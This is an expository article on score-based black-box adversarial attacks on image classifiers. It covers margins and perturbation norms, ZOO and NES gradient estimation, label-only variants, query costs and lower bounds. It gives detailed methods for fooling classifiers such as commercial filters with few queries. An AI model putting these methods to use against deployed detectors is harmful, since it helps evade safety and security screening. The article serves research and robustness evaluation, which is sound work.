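# Score-based black-box attacks on classifiers, and the pursuit of fewer queries and smaller perturbations

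## What a score-based attack sees and what it tries to minimise

A score-based black-box attack alters a classifier's input to make it give a wrong answer, when the attacker can see only the numerical scores that the classifier returns for each input submitted. The attacker cannot see the classifier's parameters or the gradients computed from them. Each submission and the scores returned for it make up one query. Since 2017 researchers have worked to reduce the number of queries and the size of the alteration, mostly in attacks on image classifiers, and above all on those trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes.

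The altered input is called an adversarial example. Szegedy and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), after finding that an imperceptible but carefully chosen change to a test image could change a network's prediction arbitrarily. They had expected small changes to leave the prediction intact, because such changes cannot alter what kind of object an image shows. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner define an adversarial example as an altered image that is close to the original under some measure of distance and that the classifier mislabels.

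### What comes back from a query

A classifier is a function that takes an input and produces one number for each class. For an image the input is a list of brightness values, usually scaled to run from 0 to 1, with one value per pixel for a grey image and three for a colour image. The last layer of a neural network produces a raw score for each class, the logit, which can be any real number. The softmax function then turns the logits z₁, …, z_K into probabilities by the rule

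p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)).

The softmax outputs each lie between 0 and 1 and together sum to 1, so users treat them as the probabilities of the classes (Carlini and Wagner, 2016, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*). The predicted label is the class with the largest output. For instance, logits of 1.95, 0.69 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10.

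"Score" covers both logits and probabilities, which give an attacker nearly the same information. An attacker who receives unrounded probabilities for every class can calculate the difference between any two logits, because it equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. The attacker cannot recover the logits themselves, since adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, but the label depends only on the differences.

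### Four levels of access

The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. Such an attacker can compute and follow the gradient of a loss function, which is the direction in which changing the input alters the loss fastest.

An attacker with score access cannot observe the gradient directly. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) defines black-box access as the ability to supply any input and receive the predicted probabilities of all classes. Some commercial services return only the few highest scores, which makes the attack harder.

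A decision-based attack uses only the predicted label. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) argued in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* that these attacks deserved their own category because deployed systems rarely expose scores or logits.

Finally, an attacker may be unable to query the target at all. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks, gives the example of a malware writer who wants to evade a victim's classifier but cannot test the malware on it first. Attackers in this position usually use a transfer attack. They build the adversarial example on a surrogate model, to which they have full access, and hope that it also fools the target.

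*Random Logit Scaling* (2026) reports that powerful score-based attacks need only dozens of queries, while decision-based attacks, which see only labels, need thousands. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) also describes score-based attacks as generally stronger. Both papers propose defences against score-based attacks, which is some incentive to stress the danger. The query counts are rough orders of magnitude and vary with the classifier and the attack goal. The attacker's objective explains the gap.

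### The margin and the query budget

Let x be an image that the classifier labels correctly as class y, and let s_k(x′) be the score of class k for an altered image x′. The margin is the true class's score minus the highest other score:

m(x′) = s_y(x′) − max s_k(x′) over all k ≠ y.

The margin is positive when the classifier gives the true class the highest score, and negative when another class scores higher. The attacker tries to minimise m(x′) under three constraints: the perturbation x′ − x must have a length of at most ε in a stated norm, x′ must remain a valid image with every component between 0 and 1, and the search must use at most Q queries. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) states the problem with this margin as the loss, and *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) also includes the query budget in the attacker's goal. The problem covers only correctly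 classified images, because an attacker needs no perturbation when the classifier is already wrong.

This is an untargeted attack, where any wrong class will do. In a targeted attack the attacker picks a class t, and the margin becomes the highest score among the other classes minus the score of t. Suppose a classifier has three classes, the true class is the first, and an attacker tries two successive changes:

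| Input | Scores | Label | Untargeted margin | Margin for target class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| First change | 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Second change | 0.42, 0.48, 0.10 | 2 | −0.06 | 0.38 |

The first change cuts the margin from 0.50 to 0.20, so the attacker keeps it and builds on it. The second pushes the margin below zero, and the untargeted attack succeeds. An attacker who saw only labels could not have told that the first change helped, because the label was class 1 before and after. A targeted attack on class 3 has made little progress, because the margin fell only through a drop in the leading class's score, and the score of class 3 has not changed.

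An attack can also compute the margin from logits instead of probabilities. The sign is the same, so the criterion for success doesn't change, but the two margins can rank candidates differently. With many classes, one candidate's top two probabilities might be 0.50 and 0.30, and another's 0.30 and 0.15. Their probability margins are 0.20 and 0.15, so the second candidate looks better. Their logit margins are about 0.51 and 0.69, so the first looks better. An attack that keeps whichever candidate has the lower loss may therefore take a different path depending on which score it uses.

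Fu and colleagues describe a loop that these attacks share. A generator proposes a new image within the perturbation budget, the attacker queries the classifier with it, and the new image replaces the best one so far only if its margin is lower. The loop stops when the margin drops below zero or the queries run out. Attacks differ mainly in the generator. Because a generator may use many queries to produce one proposal, for example to estimate a gradient, papers count queries rather than rounds of the loop.

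Queries cost money and take time. Ilyas and colleagues cite Clarifai's commercial image filter, which in 2018 charged upwards of $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500. At that rate, 10,000 queries on a single image would cost $24, and an attack of a million queries would cost about $2,400. Rate limits slow the attacker further, and a long run of near-identical images may arouse suspicion. Some defences inspect the history of queries to detect an attack in progress, which, as Fu and colleagues note, forces attackers to use fewer queries even if that takes more computing time. NIST calls the reduction of queries the primary challenge in black-box attacks. These limits do not apply everywhere, though. Suya and colleagues point to models that run on the attacker's own hardware inside an encrypted enclave, where the parameters stay hidden but nobody meters the queries.

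### Measuring the perturbation

Three norms are widely used, and each turns the list of component changes into one number. For example, a perturbation of four components might be +0.05, −0.05, 0 and +0.10.

- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any component, here 0.10.
- The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared changes, here about 0.12.
- The ℓ0 norm is the number of components changed, here 3.

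A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 components. Andriushchenko and colleagues set ε = 0.05 in their ℓ∞ experiments, following what they describe as the standard setup for comparing black-box attacks on ImageNet. The attacker can change any number of components by up to this amount, which is about 13 brightness levels on the usual scale of 0 to 255. If every component changes by the full amount, the ℓ2 length of the perturbation is 0.05 × √150,528, or about 19.4.

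Their ℓ2 experiments allow a perturbation of length 5. Spread evenly over the image, this changes each component by a little over 3 brightness levels, a quarter of what the ℓ∞ budget permits. But the attacker could also concentrate the same length in 25 components, changing each from 0 to 1, which would turn about eight pixels from black to white. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 rules that out. Neither budget contains the other, so a result in one norm does not carry over to the other.

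Conventions also vary within a norm. For ℓ0, Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once if any of its three colours changes, while a count of components can be three times as high. Brendel and colleagues report the squared ℓ2 length divided by the number of components, so a length of 5 on the image above becomes roughly 0.00017. The budget also depends on the data. For MNIST's handwritten digits, Andriushchenko and colleagues allow an ℓ∞ change of 0.3, or about 76 brightness levels, which would be conspicuous in a photograph.

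Perturbations are kept small because a visible change may give the attack away, and a large one may alter what the image shows, so that the classifier's new label is no longer an error. According to Suya and colleagues, evaluations of black-box attacks implicitly assume that the true label survives the perturbation. The norm bound replaces a human check of that assumption, but it is an imperfect substitute, since no distance metric matches human perception of similarity, as Carlini and Wagner concede.

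Real attackers may not care much whether their changes are visible. NIST describes a study by Apruzzese and colleagues of a commercial detector of phishing pages. Among 4,600 samples that the image classifier had marked uncertain, they identified 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images, without using optimisation. A small norm is therefore best understood as a condition that makes experiments comparable and keeps the true label fixed, and only in some settings as something an attacker needs.

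### Success rates and query counts

Researchers usually report the success rate and the average and median number of queries. The success rate is the share of correctly classified inputs for which the attack finds an adversarial example within both budgets; some papers give its complement, the failure rate. The average can be much higher than the median because a few images need thousands of queries each. In the ℓ∞ experiments of Andriushchenko and colleagues on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, the Square Attack needed an average of 197 queries and a median of 24.

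In those experiments, with a limit of 10,000 queries per image, the query statistics cover only the successful attacks. An attack that fails on the hard images can therefore appear more efficient than it is, because its average excludes them. In the ℓ2 results on Inception v3, SimBA-DCT, an earlier attack, averaged 651 queries against 1,100 for the Square Attack, but it failed on 35.5% of images and the Square Attack on 7.1%. When Andriushchenko and colleagues recomputed the averages over images on which all three of the attacks they compared had succeeded, SimBA-DCT averaged 647 queries and the Square Attack 352. The averages also depend on the query limit, since raising it adds slow successes, which can increase both the success rate and the average.

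### A fixed budget or the smallest perturbation

So far ε has been fixed. The attacker wants any adversarial example within that distance, and an attack that finds one in fewer queries is better. Other researchers instead look for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. They minimise ‖x′ − x‖ subject to the classifier mislabelling x′, so distance becomes the objective instead of a constraint.

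Szegedy and colleagues made this second problem manageable for a white-box attacker by minimising a weighted sum of the squared distance and a loss that falls as the classifier's output moves towards the wrong label. They then searched for the weight that gave the closest adversarial example. Each weight requires a new optimisation, which means more queries for a black-box attacker. Brendel and colleagues instead start from an image that the classifier already mislabels, however distorted, and move it step by step towards the original.

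*BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of black-box attacks, associates the smallest-perturbation problem with decision-based attacks and the fixed-budget problem with score-based ones. This broadly matches common practice, but early score-based attacks adapted Carlini and Wagner's white-box method, including its aim of minimising the perturbation. Suya and colleagues find that attacks that estimate gradients are better at shrinking the perturbation, whereas gradient-free attacks tend to do better under a fixed budget, especially in the ℓ∞ norm.

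Comparisons across the two problems can easily mislead. An attack on the fixed-budget problem gains nothing by staying well inside its limit, and the Square Attack is designed to place nearly all its candidates at the edge of the allowed region and stop at the first success. An attack that seeks the smallest perturbation keeps querying after its first success, and Andriushchenko and colleagues left most such attacks out of their comparison because they need significantly more queries. A fixed-budget attack can also search for small perturbations if it is run repeatedly, with each run halving the interval that contains the smallest workable ε. Starting from 13 brightness levels, it takes about four runs to locate that value to within one level. The runs at small ε are likely to use the most queries, since an attack that fails uses its entire query budget.

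## Estimating the gradient from scores, 2017 to 2018

Before 2017, black-box attacks on neural networks usually relied on a surrogate model, as Chen, Zhang and colleagues noted in *ZOO* (2017). Papernot and colleagues pioneered this method. They queried the target for labels, trained a substitute network on them, and used it for a transfer attack. Transfer is unreliable when the attacker wants a particular class. Ilyas and colleagues cite an attack on Clarifai's commercial classifier in which only 18% of the targeted examples transferred from an ensemble of ImageNet models.

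Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan (2016), in *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks*, had already attacked classifiers without a surrogate model. Their local search uses only the true class's probability and the list of top-ranked classes. In each round it perturbs a few pixels, measures how each change affects that probability, and uses the results to update the image. On ImageNet it altered about 0.5% of the pixels on average. According to Ilyas and colleagues, its most successful attack on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, fooled the classifier 70% of the time and took 17,000 queries on average. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan described their search as implicitly approximating the gradient, which Chen and colleagues estimated explicitly.

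### How ZOO works

ZOO stands for zeroth-order optimisation, which means minimising a function by using only its values. Chen and colleagues started from Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack. For an original image x and a target class t, ZOO minimises

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · f(x′), where f(x′) = max{ max log p_i(x′) − log p_t(x′), 0 },

and the inner maximum runs over all classes i other than t. The first term is the squared ℓ2 length of the perturbation. The second is the targeted margin, computed from the logarithms of the probabilities and cut off at zero, so that it vanishes once the target class wins. The weight c sets the balance between the two.

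Carlini and Wagner computed f from the logits. The logarithmic version has the same value when the probabilities are unrounded, because the difference between two log probabilities equals the difference between the corresponding logits. Chen and colleagues found the logarithm essential, because a well-trained network often gives one class nearly all the probability. If the target class starts at 0.0006%, doubling its probability changes an ordinary probability margin by 0.000006 but lowers the logarithmic margin by about 0.69.

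To estimate the slope of the loss L for component i, the attacker queries the classifier twice, once with that component raised by a small amount h and once with it lowered:

g_i ≈ [L(x′ + h·e_i) − L(x′ − h·e_i)] / 2h.

Here e_i is a list of zeros with a 1 in position i. The curvature of the loss adds the same amount to both values, so it cancels in the subtraction and leaves an error proportional to h². Chen and colleagues set h = 0.0001. On a brightness scale of 0 to 1, that is about a fortieth of the step between adjacent levels in an ordinary 8-bit image, so the attack assumes a classifier that accepts unrounded pixel values.

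This symmetric difference is accurate but takes two queries for each component of the image. Inception-v3 takes images of 299 by 299 pixels in three colours, or 268,203 components, so one full gradient takes 536,406 queries. At the Clarifai price quoted earlier, that would cost nearly $1,300. A white-box attack may follow the gradient for hundreds of steps, recomputing it at each one.

ZOO therefore uses coordinate descent instead of computing a full gradient. It picks a component at random, estimates its slope with two queries, changes that component, and repeats. In practice, Chen and colleagues updated 128 components at a time, using 256 queries per iteration. They set the size of each change with Adam, an update rule that keeps running averages of each component's past slopes. They also tried Newton's method, which divides the slope by an estimate of the curvature, but Adam usually gave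 smaller perturbations in less time.

Large images needed three further devices:

- **A reduced attack space.** ZOO optimises a small perturbation of 32 by 32 pixels and enlarges it to the size of the image by interpolation. This leaves 3,072 numbers to adjust, an 87th of the original count.
- **Hierarchical refinement.** A coarse perturbation may be unable to fool the classifier at all. When progress stalls, ZOO enlarges the perturbation to 64 by 64 and then 128 by 128 pixels, and continues from the coarse solution.
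- **Importance sampling.** ZOO divides the image into 8 by 8 regions and picks components more often from regions where the perturbation has already grown large. These tend to lie near the main object.

### What ZOO achieved and what it cost

Chen and colleagues compared ZOO with Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack and with the same attack run on a surrogate. Each cell gives the success rate and the average ℓ2 length of the perturbation.

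| Data and goal | White-box attack | ZOO with Adam | Attack through a surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, untargeted | 100%, 1.48 | 100%, 1.50 | 33.3%, 3.61 |
| MNIST, targeted | 100%, 2.01 | 98.9%, 1.99 | 26.7%, 5.27 |
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 100%, 0.18 | 100%, 0.20 | 25.3%, 2.97 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 100%, 0.38 | 96.8%, 0.40 | 5.3%, 5.74 |
| ImageNet, untargeted | 100%, 0.37 | 88.9%, 1.20 | not run |

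On small images, ZOO nearly matched the white-box attack in both success and distortion. The surrogate did far worse, even though it had the same architecture as the target, which a real attacker might not know. However, it was trained on only 150 starting images and synthetic variations of them. A cruder surrogate attack, which takes one large step along the sign of the gradient, succeeded in 76.1% of untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10 but only 11.5% of targeted ones. The step changed each component by 0.4, or about 102 brightness levels.

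On ImageNet, ZOO's perturbations were about three times as long as the white-box attack's, and the attack failed on roughly one image in nine. Chen and colleagues didn't test a surrogate attack on ImageNet because they considered it impractical to train a surrogate large enough to imitate Inception-v3. The Clarifai attack had avoided such training by using networks already trained on ImageNet, so the experiment doesn't rule out surrogates for large images.

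Chen and colleagues report iterations and running times, from which the number of queries can be calculated. They stopped each untargeted ImageNet attack after 1,500 iterations, which took about 20 minutes. At 256 queries per iteration, that is 384,000 queries, fewer than it would take to estimate the full gradient of the original image once. In the reduced space, 384,000 queries are enough to update every component about 62 times.

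The ZOO paper reports only one targeted attack on ImageNet, a deliberately hard one. It started from an image of a bagel that the classifier recognised with 97% confidence and on which the untargeted attack had failed, and aimed to have it classified as a grand piano. ZOO first succeeded at iteration 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries, and used the remaining iterations, up to 20,000, to shrink the perturbation to an ℓ2 length of 3.4. The attack failed without hierarchical refinement, and without importance sampling it needed another 2,176 iterations, or over half a million more queries, to first succeed. Because they use a single image, these comparisons indicate that both techniques helped but not how much they would help in general.

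### Random directions in place of single components

Ilyas and colleagues replaced single components with random directions that change every component at once. They adapted natural evolution strategies (NES), an existing method for optimisation without derivatives. Let F be the loss, for example the negative logarithm of the target class's probability. NES works with the average loss over a cloud of images around the current one:

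J(x) = E[F(x + σδ)],

where every component of δ is an independent draw from the standard normal distribution and σ sets the width of the cloud. Averaging smooths the loss, and when σ is small the gradient of J is close to that of F.

The gradient of J can be computed without differentiating F. Write θ = x + σδ for a point in the cloud. Its probability density is proportional to exp(−‖θ − x‖₂² / 2σ²). Moving x changes only this density, and the gradient of its logarithm with respect to x is (θ − x)/σ², which equals δ/σ. The gradient of the average is therefore

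∇J(x) = E[F(x + σδ) · δ] / σ.

An attacker could estimate this by querying random points, multiplying each loss by its δ, dividing by σ and averaging. The result would be very noisy. If the loss is about 10 and σ is 0.001, each term is about 10,000 times δ, and almost all of that comes from the loss's value instead of its slope.

Opposite pairs remove most of this noise. Since δ and −δ are equally likely, the attacker can query both and subtract. With n queries, or n/2 pairs, the estimate becomes

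ĝ = (1/nσ) · Σ [F(x + σδ_i) − F(x − σδ_i)] · δ_i, summed over the n/2 pairs.

The overall level of the loss cancels out. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) point out in *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples*, an earlier version of the work, that this leaves a finite difference along each random direction. The method measures the slope along δ_i and multiplies it by δ_i.

An example with two components shows why the average recovers the gradient. Suppose the gradient is (2, −1) and the directions are (1, 1) and (1, −1). The slope along the first direction is 2 − 1 = 1, which contributes 1 × (1, 1) = (1, 1). The slope along the second is 2 + 1 = 3, which contributes 3 × (1, −1) = (3, −3). The average of the two contributions is (2, −1), which is the gradient. With normally distributed directions, the estimate equals the gradient only on average, and a few directions in a large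 space give a rough estimate.

The attack then applies projected gradient descent, a standard white-box procedure, to the estimate. Each step moves every component by a fixed amount η against the sign of its estimated slope, and clips any component that has moved more than ε from the original:

x_new = clip(x_old − η · sign(ĝ), x_original − ε, x_original + ε).

Ilyas and colleagues also used momentum, which carries information over from earlier estimates and so averages out some of their noise.

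They tested the attack on 1,000 ImageNet test images, with Inception-v3 as the classifier, a randomly chosen target class for each image, an ℓ∞ perturbation limit of ε = 0.05 and at most a million queries per image. They set σ to 0.001, η to 0.01 and the number of queries per estimate to 50. The attack succeeded on 99.2% of the images with a median of 11,550 queries, or 231 steps. The 2017 version reports the same success rate with a mean of 24,780 queries, so some images needed far more queries than the typical one. On CIFAR-10 it reports 99.6% success and a mean of 4,910 queries. They also adapted the method to classifiers that return only some scores or none, but these attacks needed many more queries.

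### Why such a rough estimate is enough

Fifty queries give only 25 directions in a space of 268,203 dimensions. The cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is typically about √(25/268,203), or 0.01, so the two are almost perpendicular. If all the components of the gradient have the same magnitude, the estimate gets the sign right for about 50.4% of them.

With so many components, that small excess means a signed step moves about 2,000 more of them in the right direction than in the wrong one. Coordinate descent with the same 50 queries estimates the slopes of 25 components accurately and moves only those. If the attacker may change every component by up to ε and the loss is close to linear, using random directions therefore makes about 80 times as much progress per query.

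The advantage depends on the norm. For a step of fixed ℓ2 length, progress depends on the cosine between the estimated and true gradients, which is about 0.01 for either 25 random components or 25 random directions. Ilyas and colleagues write that NES estimates gradients in far fewer queries than typical finite-difference methods. This is true in that NES gives some estimate of every component from any number of queries, but the estimate is no more accurate for a given number. *Linear interpolation gives better gradients than Gaussian smoothing in derivative-free optimization* (2019) argues that fitting a linear function to the sampled values gives more accurate gradients than averaging over normally distributed directions, from the same number of samples. *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization* (Berahas, Cao and colleagues, 2019)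 derives how many samples each method needs for reliable descent, and its guarantees for random smoothing hold only with a certain probability. An attacker can tolerate a bad step more easily than these analyses assume, since the next estimate can correct it.

### Was the gain really a hundredfold?

Ilyas and colleagues claim that their NES attack needs two to three orders of magnitude fewer queries than earlier gradient-estimation attacks such as ZOO. ZOO's 3.9 million queries for the bagel are about 340 times the NES median of 11,550, which fits that claim. But the ZOO figure comes from one image, chosen because it had resisted an easier attack, with an extremely unlikely target class. The NES figure covers 1,000 random images with random targets.

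ZOO also seeks the smallest perturbation, while the NES attack works within a fixed budget and stops at its first success. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 on Inception-v3 allows an ℓ2 length of up to 0.05 × √268,203, or about 25.9. ZOO's final perturbation of the bagel image had an ℓ2 length of 3.4, and its untargeted perturbations averaged 1.2. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare the attacks directly, because the norms are incompatible and ZOO runs for a preset number of iterations.

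In another rough comparison, ZOO's untargeted attacks used 384,000 queries, about 33 times the NES median, although NES was solving the harder, targeted problem. This ratio is also inflated, because Chen and colleagues stopped the attack at 384,000 queries, and it probably succeeded much earlier on many images. NES very likely still saved many queries, particularly since it didn't use a reduced attack space. The experiments don't establish how much of the saving came from the estimator and how much from allowing larger perturbations and stopping at the first success.

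### Bounds that grow with the input

Optimisation theorists had studied random directions well before anyone used them to attack classifiers. Nesterov (2011) proved in *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions* that methods using random directions usually need at most d times as many iterations as ordinary gradient methods, where d is the number of components. The journal version by Nesterov and Spokoiny (2015) proves this for both smooth and non-smooth convex functions, which have no local minimum worse than their global minimum.

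Duchi, Jordan and colleagues showed in *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization* (2013) that the factor d is unavoidable in general. For convex problems in which each evaluation uses a random sample of data, a method given gradients needs on the order of 1/α² steps to come within α of the minimum, while a method given two function values per step needs on the order of d/α². They proved matching lower bounds, so no algorithm can improve on these rates across the whole class of problems by more than a constant or, in some settings, a logarithmic factor.

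Using m pairs per step instead of one cuts the number of steps by a factor of about m, as long as m is much smaller than d. The total number of queries hardly changes, so in this theory it matters little whether an attacker averages 25 directions or 100. But if the two values in a pair don't share the same random sample, the number of queries needed can rise to the order of d²/α². An attacker would face a similar difficulty if the classifier added fresh noise to every answer.

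The experiments show a much weaker dependence on d. Inception-v3 has 87 times as many input components as the CIFAR-10 classifier, yet the mean number of NES queries was only five times as high. The median ImageNet attack used one query for every 23 components. These results don't contradict the theorems, which concern the worst case in a class of convex problems. A classifier's loss is generally not convex in the image, and the attacker only has to push the margin below zero, which may happen far from any minimum. The attacker also has more room in a larger image, since an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05 permits an ℓ2 length of 2.8 on CIFAR-10 and 25.9 on Inception-v3. The two classifiers also differ in training and number of classes, so the factor of five does not isolate the effect of d.

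### Lower bounds on attacks themselves

Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, asked how many queries any attacker must make. Suppose a white-box attacker with unlimited computing power could find adversarial examples for a share η of inputs. They define the query complexity as the fewest queries a black-box attacker needs to do so for a share η/2, with probability at least 0.99 over the random choice of training data. The black-box attacker also has unlimited computing power and knows the data distribution, the true labels and the learning algorithm, but not the training set. The classifier has two classes and returns only labels.

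Their general bound comes from counting the perturbation rules an attacker can choose among, where each rule assigns a perturbation to every input. There are at most 2^q possible sequences of q yes-or-no answers, so a deterministic attacker can choose among at most 2^q rules. If P is the highest probability that any single rule works against a randomly trained classifier, the attacker succeeds with probability at most 2^q · P. It therefore needs at least log₂(0.99/P) queries to succeed with probability 0.99. If no rule works against more than one classifier in a million, the attacker needs at least 20 queries. Głuch and Urbanke conclude that a learning algorithm is harder to attack when its decision boundary, the surface between the two classes, varies more unpredictably with the training data.

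Głuch and Urbanke then applied the bound to two artificial tasks. In the first, the data lie on two parallel line segments. Attacking a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example, then requires a number of queries at least proportional to the number of training examples. They expect a linear classifier to require only a constant number, since two binary searches locate its boundary line. In the second task, a simple neural network is trained to separate two concentric spheres in d dimensions. They proved a bound of order d for a simplified model of the network's errors, and they conjecture that the network itself is at least as hard to attack.

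None of this gives a lower bound on the number of queries ZOO or NES needs. Each score carries many more bits than a yes-or-no label, and the counting bound is divided by the number of bits per answer. Głuch and Urbanke also count the queries needed to prepare an attack on the whole data distribution, after which the attacker loses access to the classifier, whereas ZOO and NES make new queries for every image.

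## How much of the classifier's output the attack needs

The NES attack's median of 11,550 queries is for a classifier that returns the probability of every class. Ilyas and colleagues also attacked the same Inception-v3 network when it returned only the top class and its probability, and when it returned only the top label. All three experiments used targeted attacks with random target classes and an ℓ∞ limit of ε = 0.05. For scale, the last column below applies the Clarifai price quoted earlier.

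| Output for each query | Images | Success rate | Median queries | Cost per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All probabilities | 1,000 | 99.2% | 11,550 | $28 |
| Top label and its probability | 1,000 | 93.6% | 49,624 | $119 |
| Top label only | 100 | 90% | about 2.7 million | about $6,500 |

Hiding all but the top probability multiplied the median number of queries by about 4, and hiding that one too multiplied it by another 54. The label-only experiment used a tenth as many images, so its success rate is uncertain by about six percentage points either way. The label-only attack may therefore fail no more often than the attack that uses one probability. The difference in queries is much too large to be due to chance.

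### Starting from the target class

In a targeted attack on ImageNet, the target class usually starts with a negligible probability. If the classifier returns only its top class, the attacker can't tell whether a change has made the target more likely. Ilyas and colleagues avoided this problem by starting from a photograph of the target class and gradually turning it into the original image. To have a picture of skiers classified as a dog, for example, the attacker starts with a picture of a dog and proceeds as follows:

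1. Clip the dog picture so that no component differs from the skiing picture by more than 0.5.
2. Estimate the gradient of the dog class's probability with NES, using 50 queries.
3. Take a step that raises this probability, and clip the result to the current limit.
4. If "dog" disappears from the returned classes, try smaller steps. If the smallest one also fails, go back to the previous image, loosen the limit and halve the size of future reductions.
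5. Otherwise tighten the limit by 0.001 and repeat from step 2, until the limit reaches 0.05.

When the classifier returns only one class, the attack keeps the image in the target class throughout and has to bring it closer to the original. Raising the target class's probability lets the attack make the next reduction in distance without losing that label.

Both this attack and the one with full output estimate the gradient of the target class's probability without using the other 999 probabilities. Full output helps because it includes the target's probability even when the target ranks far down the list, so the attacker can start from the original image.

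Some of the extra queries come from the schedule. Going from 0.5 to 0.05 in steps of 0.001 takes 450 reductions, which at 50 queries per gradient estimate is 22,500 queries, nearly half the median. The released code contains further adjustments, so the actual minimum may differ, but the fourfold increase probably overstates the effect of the missing probabilities.

### Rebuilding a score from labels

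With labels alone, the attacker has no probability to raise, so Ilyas and colleagues built a substitute. Suppose the classifier returns its k highest-ranked labels in order. They define a discretised score

R(x) = k − rank of the target class.

If the classifier returns five labels and the target is second, R is 3. If it returns only one, all the attacker learns is whether the target came first. Almost any small change to the image leaves that answer the same, so it gives no slope to follow. Ilyas and colleagues therefore averaged R over noisy copies of the image:

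S(x) = E[R(x + δ)],

where each component of δ is a random number between −0.001 and 0.001. They estimated S from 50 copies and then ran the previous attack with S in place of the target's probability.

When the classifier returns only one label, S depends only on the share of noisy copies that the classifier assigns to the target class. If 48 of 50 copies of one image keep the target label and only 30 of 50 copies of another do, the first image probably lies further inside the target's region. This works only near the decision boundary, because further inside the region every copy keeps the label and S does not change.

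The substitute accounts for nearly all of the extra queries. Each of the 50 points in a gradient estimate now needs 50 noisy copies, so one estimate takes 2,500 queries. The label-only attack's 2.7 million queries are therefore enough for about 1,080 gradient estimates, while the median for the attack with one probability is enough for about 990. The two attacks took about the same number of steps, but the label-only attack used 50 queries for each one the other used. Its values were still rougher, since a share measured on 50 copies has a standard error of up to 0.07.

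The 2.7 million queries therefore reflect this particular substitute, and later label-only attacks need far fewer. Suya and colleagues compared one of them, SignFlip, with two attacks that also use the top class's probability. These were the attack of Ilyas and colleagues, the only one of the 164 surveyed attacks designed for a classifier that returns just its highest scores, and their own adaptation of the Square Attack. In targeted attacks limited to 100,000 queries, the adaptation clearly beat the older method as the number of queries grew, but SignFlip mostly beat the adaptation without using the probability.

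An attacker who receives a probability can always ignore it, so having it can't make the attack harder. The comparison therefore shows that existing methods make poor use of a single probability. Access to full scores still helps a great deal. Suya and colleagues put the success rate of the best label-only attack at 20% within 10,000 queries, compared with nearly 100% for attacks that see every score.

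### What probabilities reveal about logits

The earlier rule that log probabilities differ by the same amount as logits follows from the softmax formula. Taking its logarithm gives

log p_i = z_i − log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)).

The second term is the same for every class, so it cancels when the attacker subtracts one log probability from another:

log p_i − log p_j = z_i − z_j.

An attacker with unrounded probabilities for all classes can therefore calculate the logit margin exactly, and would gain nothing from receiving logits instead.

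The same subtraction works for any two classes in a shorter list. An untargeted attack needs only the top two probabilities, because the margin is between the true class and the most probable other class, and these rank first and second until the attack succeeds. A targeted attack also needs the target's probability, which may be hundreds of places further down.

Even a single probability p for the top class narrows down the untargeted margin. Its log odds are

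log(p / (1 − p)) = z₁ − log(sum of exp(z_j) over all other classes).

The last term is at least as large as the highest other logit and exceeds it by at most log(K − 1), which is 6.9 for 1,000 classes. The margin is therefore between the log odds and the log odds plus 6.9. It is close to the log odds when one other class has most of the remaining probability.

### Rounding and saturation

These formulas need precise probabilities. Suppose only two classes have appreciable probability, so that p = 1/(1 + exp(−m)) for a logit margin m. The table shows what the attacker sees as the margin falls.

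| Logit margin | Top probability | To three decimals | To four decimals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.999955 | 1.000 | 1.0000 |
| 9 | 0.999877 | 1.000 | 0.9999 |
| 8 | 0.999665 | 1.000 | 0.9997 |
| 7 | 0.999089 | 0.999 | 0.9991 |
| 2 | 0.880797 | 0.881 | 0.8808 |
| 1 | 0.731059 | 0.731 | 0.7311 |

When the logit margin falls from 10 to 9, the attacker is a tenth of the way to success, but probabilities rounded to three decimals do not change until the margin reaches about 7.6. The softmax function is saturated at such large margins, meaning that large changes in the logits barely affect the probabilities. A fall from 2 to 1 changes the top probability about 1,900 times as much as a fall from 10 to 9.

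Without rounding, the attacker can undo the saturation by taking logarithms, as ZOO does. Rounding to three decimals prevents this because the second class's probability becomes zero, which has no logarithm.

Rounding the classifier's output especially affects gradient estimators, because they compare images that are almost identical. Aithal and Li (2021), in *Mitigating Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Output Noise Perturbation*, measured how much the probabilities of classes other than the top one change between two such queries. On Inception-v3, with a sampling width of 0.00001, the average change was 0.00000005 and the median was less than a tenth of that. A rounding step of 0.001 is 20,000 times the average change, so the two rounded values will nearly always be equal and the estimated slope will be zero. Occasionally the two values will fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary,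 and the estimated slope will be far too large.

Ilyas and colleagues sampled a hundred times as widely, with σ = 0.001. If the change grows in proportion, it averages about 0.000005, or 1/200 of the rounding step. An attacker could sample even more widely, but would then be estimating the slope over a larger region, where the loss may curve.

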